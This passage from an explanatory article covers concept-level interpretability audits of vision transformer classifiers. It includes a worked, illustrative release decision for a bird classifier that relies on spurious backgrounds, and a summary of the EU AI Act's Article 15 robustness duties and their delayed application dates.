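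Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture.

The choice of test inputs also matters. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of interpretability research is to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that seems to do one thing on ordinary photographs might do another on unusual ones, which are the images an auditor most needs to understand.

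None of this evidence comes from a ViT classifier. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compared SAE features with neurons on ViTs, and people found the SAE features easier to interpret at every layer. An SAE therefore remains the better tool for an initial search. But ViT-Base has only 36,864 neurons across its MLP blocks, and switching them off adds no reconstruction error. Testing them as well takes little extra work, and a cue found in both searches is unlikely to be an artifact of the SAE's dictionary. The neuron search doesn't cover the attention heads, though.

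### A worked release decision

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer wants to release a bird classifier as a general photo app and has decided in advance that it must classify at least 80% of every group correctly. On the audit set, the model does worst on waterbirds on land, classifying 80 of 133 images (60%) correctly. With an uncertainty of about plus or minus 8 points, the true accuracy is probably between 52% and 68%, so the model clearly fails the requirement.

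Switching off a background concept raises accuracy in this group by 18 points, to 78%. Switching off the same number of random concepts changes it by 2 points on average. If the targeted ablation corrects 28 predictions and makes 4 correct ones wrong, the net gain is 24 of 133 birds, or 18 points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{32}/133$, or 4 points. The gain is therefore unlikely to be explained by sampling noise or the general effect of an ablation.

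The result supports the claim that the model relies on whatever the feature represents, and that this reliance causes errors on waterbirds on land. It doesn't yet show that the feature represents only the background. The model still misclassifies 29 of the 133 birds, perhaps because of other cues or because the birds are hard to recognise. And if the auditor picked this concept for its large effect on the same 133 images, 18 points is probably an overestimate of that effect.

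The ablated model doesn't clearly pass either. Its accuracy is 78%, plus or minus about 7 points, so the true value could be above or below 80%. The auditor should collect three kinds of data before the developer decides what to do.

The first is the model's accuracy on the other three groups with the concept switched off, along with class scores for the same birds on swapped backgrounds. These would show whether the ablation did more than move the decision threshold.

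The second is a new set of waterbirds on land, preferably real photographs from several sources. With 133 images, a model with a true accuracy of 85% has only about a 36% chance of producing a 95% interval entirely above 80%. With 400 images, the chance is about 78%.

The third factor is how often the failing group will occur in use. If waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of 10,000 photographs, the same share as in the Waterbirds training set, a model with 60% accuracy on that group will misclassify about 48 of them. If the app is popular in city parks and the share is 20%, it will misclassify about 800.

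For now, the developer shouldn't release the classifier as a general app. A restricted release for a fixed camera over open water could be reasonable if a test on that camera's images meets the requirement. The developer has to be able to enforce the restriction, so an instruction telling users not to photograph ducks on lawns would not be enough.

Repair is the next step for the general app. The developer could retrain the last layer on balanced images or keep the concept switched off, then run the whole audit again. The 400 fresh images must play no part in the repair. Their result could lead to these decisions:

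| Waterbirds on land correct after repair | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 344 of 400 (86%) | 83–89% | Release, if the other groups also pass and the new audit finds no serious cue |
| 328 of 400 (82%) | 78–86% | Collect more images, and allow only restricted use until then |
| 280 of 400 (70%) | 66–74% | Withhold the general app and try another repair |

If the developer tries several repairs on the same 400 images and keeps the best, the score will again be too high, so each new attempt needs new images or a stricter limit.

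The right requirement depends on how much harm an error can do. A mislabelled duck does little harm, and the user can often see the mistake. In a skin-cancer classifier, a similar failure would miss tumours that the patient can't recognise. A developer should withhold such a model if it fails in a group of cases that staff can't identify and send to a specialist, even when average accuracy is high. For example, staff can pick out images with a coloured patch beside the lesion, but not images with a trace of the camera, because that trace isn't visible to them.

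### What the law requires before release

The EU's AI Act contains a robustness requirement that would apply to some image classifiers, but not yet in December 2026. *Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems that reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It also calls for systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within them or their surroundings. Developers must state in the instructions the accuracy levels and the metrics they used.

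The European Commission's *AI Act* page defines high-risk uses as those that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A bird app for hobbyists would not normally qualify. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI-enabled medical devices remain subject to the high-risk rules alongside the EU's existing device regulations.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to delay the duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a skin-lesion classifier sold as a medical device must still comply with the Medical Device Regulation. That regulation's general requirements for software include reliability and performance in line with the intended use, but not an analysis of the model's concepts.

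The robustness duty in Article 15 leaves much room for interpretation. The article does not specify which accuracy metric a developer must report, so it doesn't expressly require worst-group accuracy. It tasks the Commission with encouraging the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

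Technical standards could make the duty more precise, and under the Act, a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the law. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a bird classifier that labels ducks on lawns as landbirds, and then trains on its own labels, would rely even more on the background, which is a spurious cue.

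Article 15 does not require concept-level evidence. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* guide suggests documenting the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and recording robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. Accuracy by group and tests with swapped backgrounds would fit this well. A concept-level audit could help the developer choose which conditions to test.
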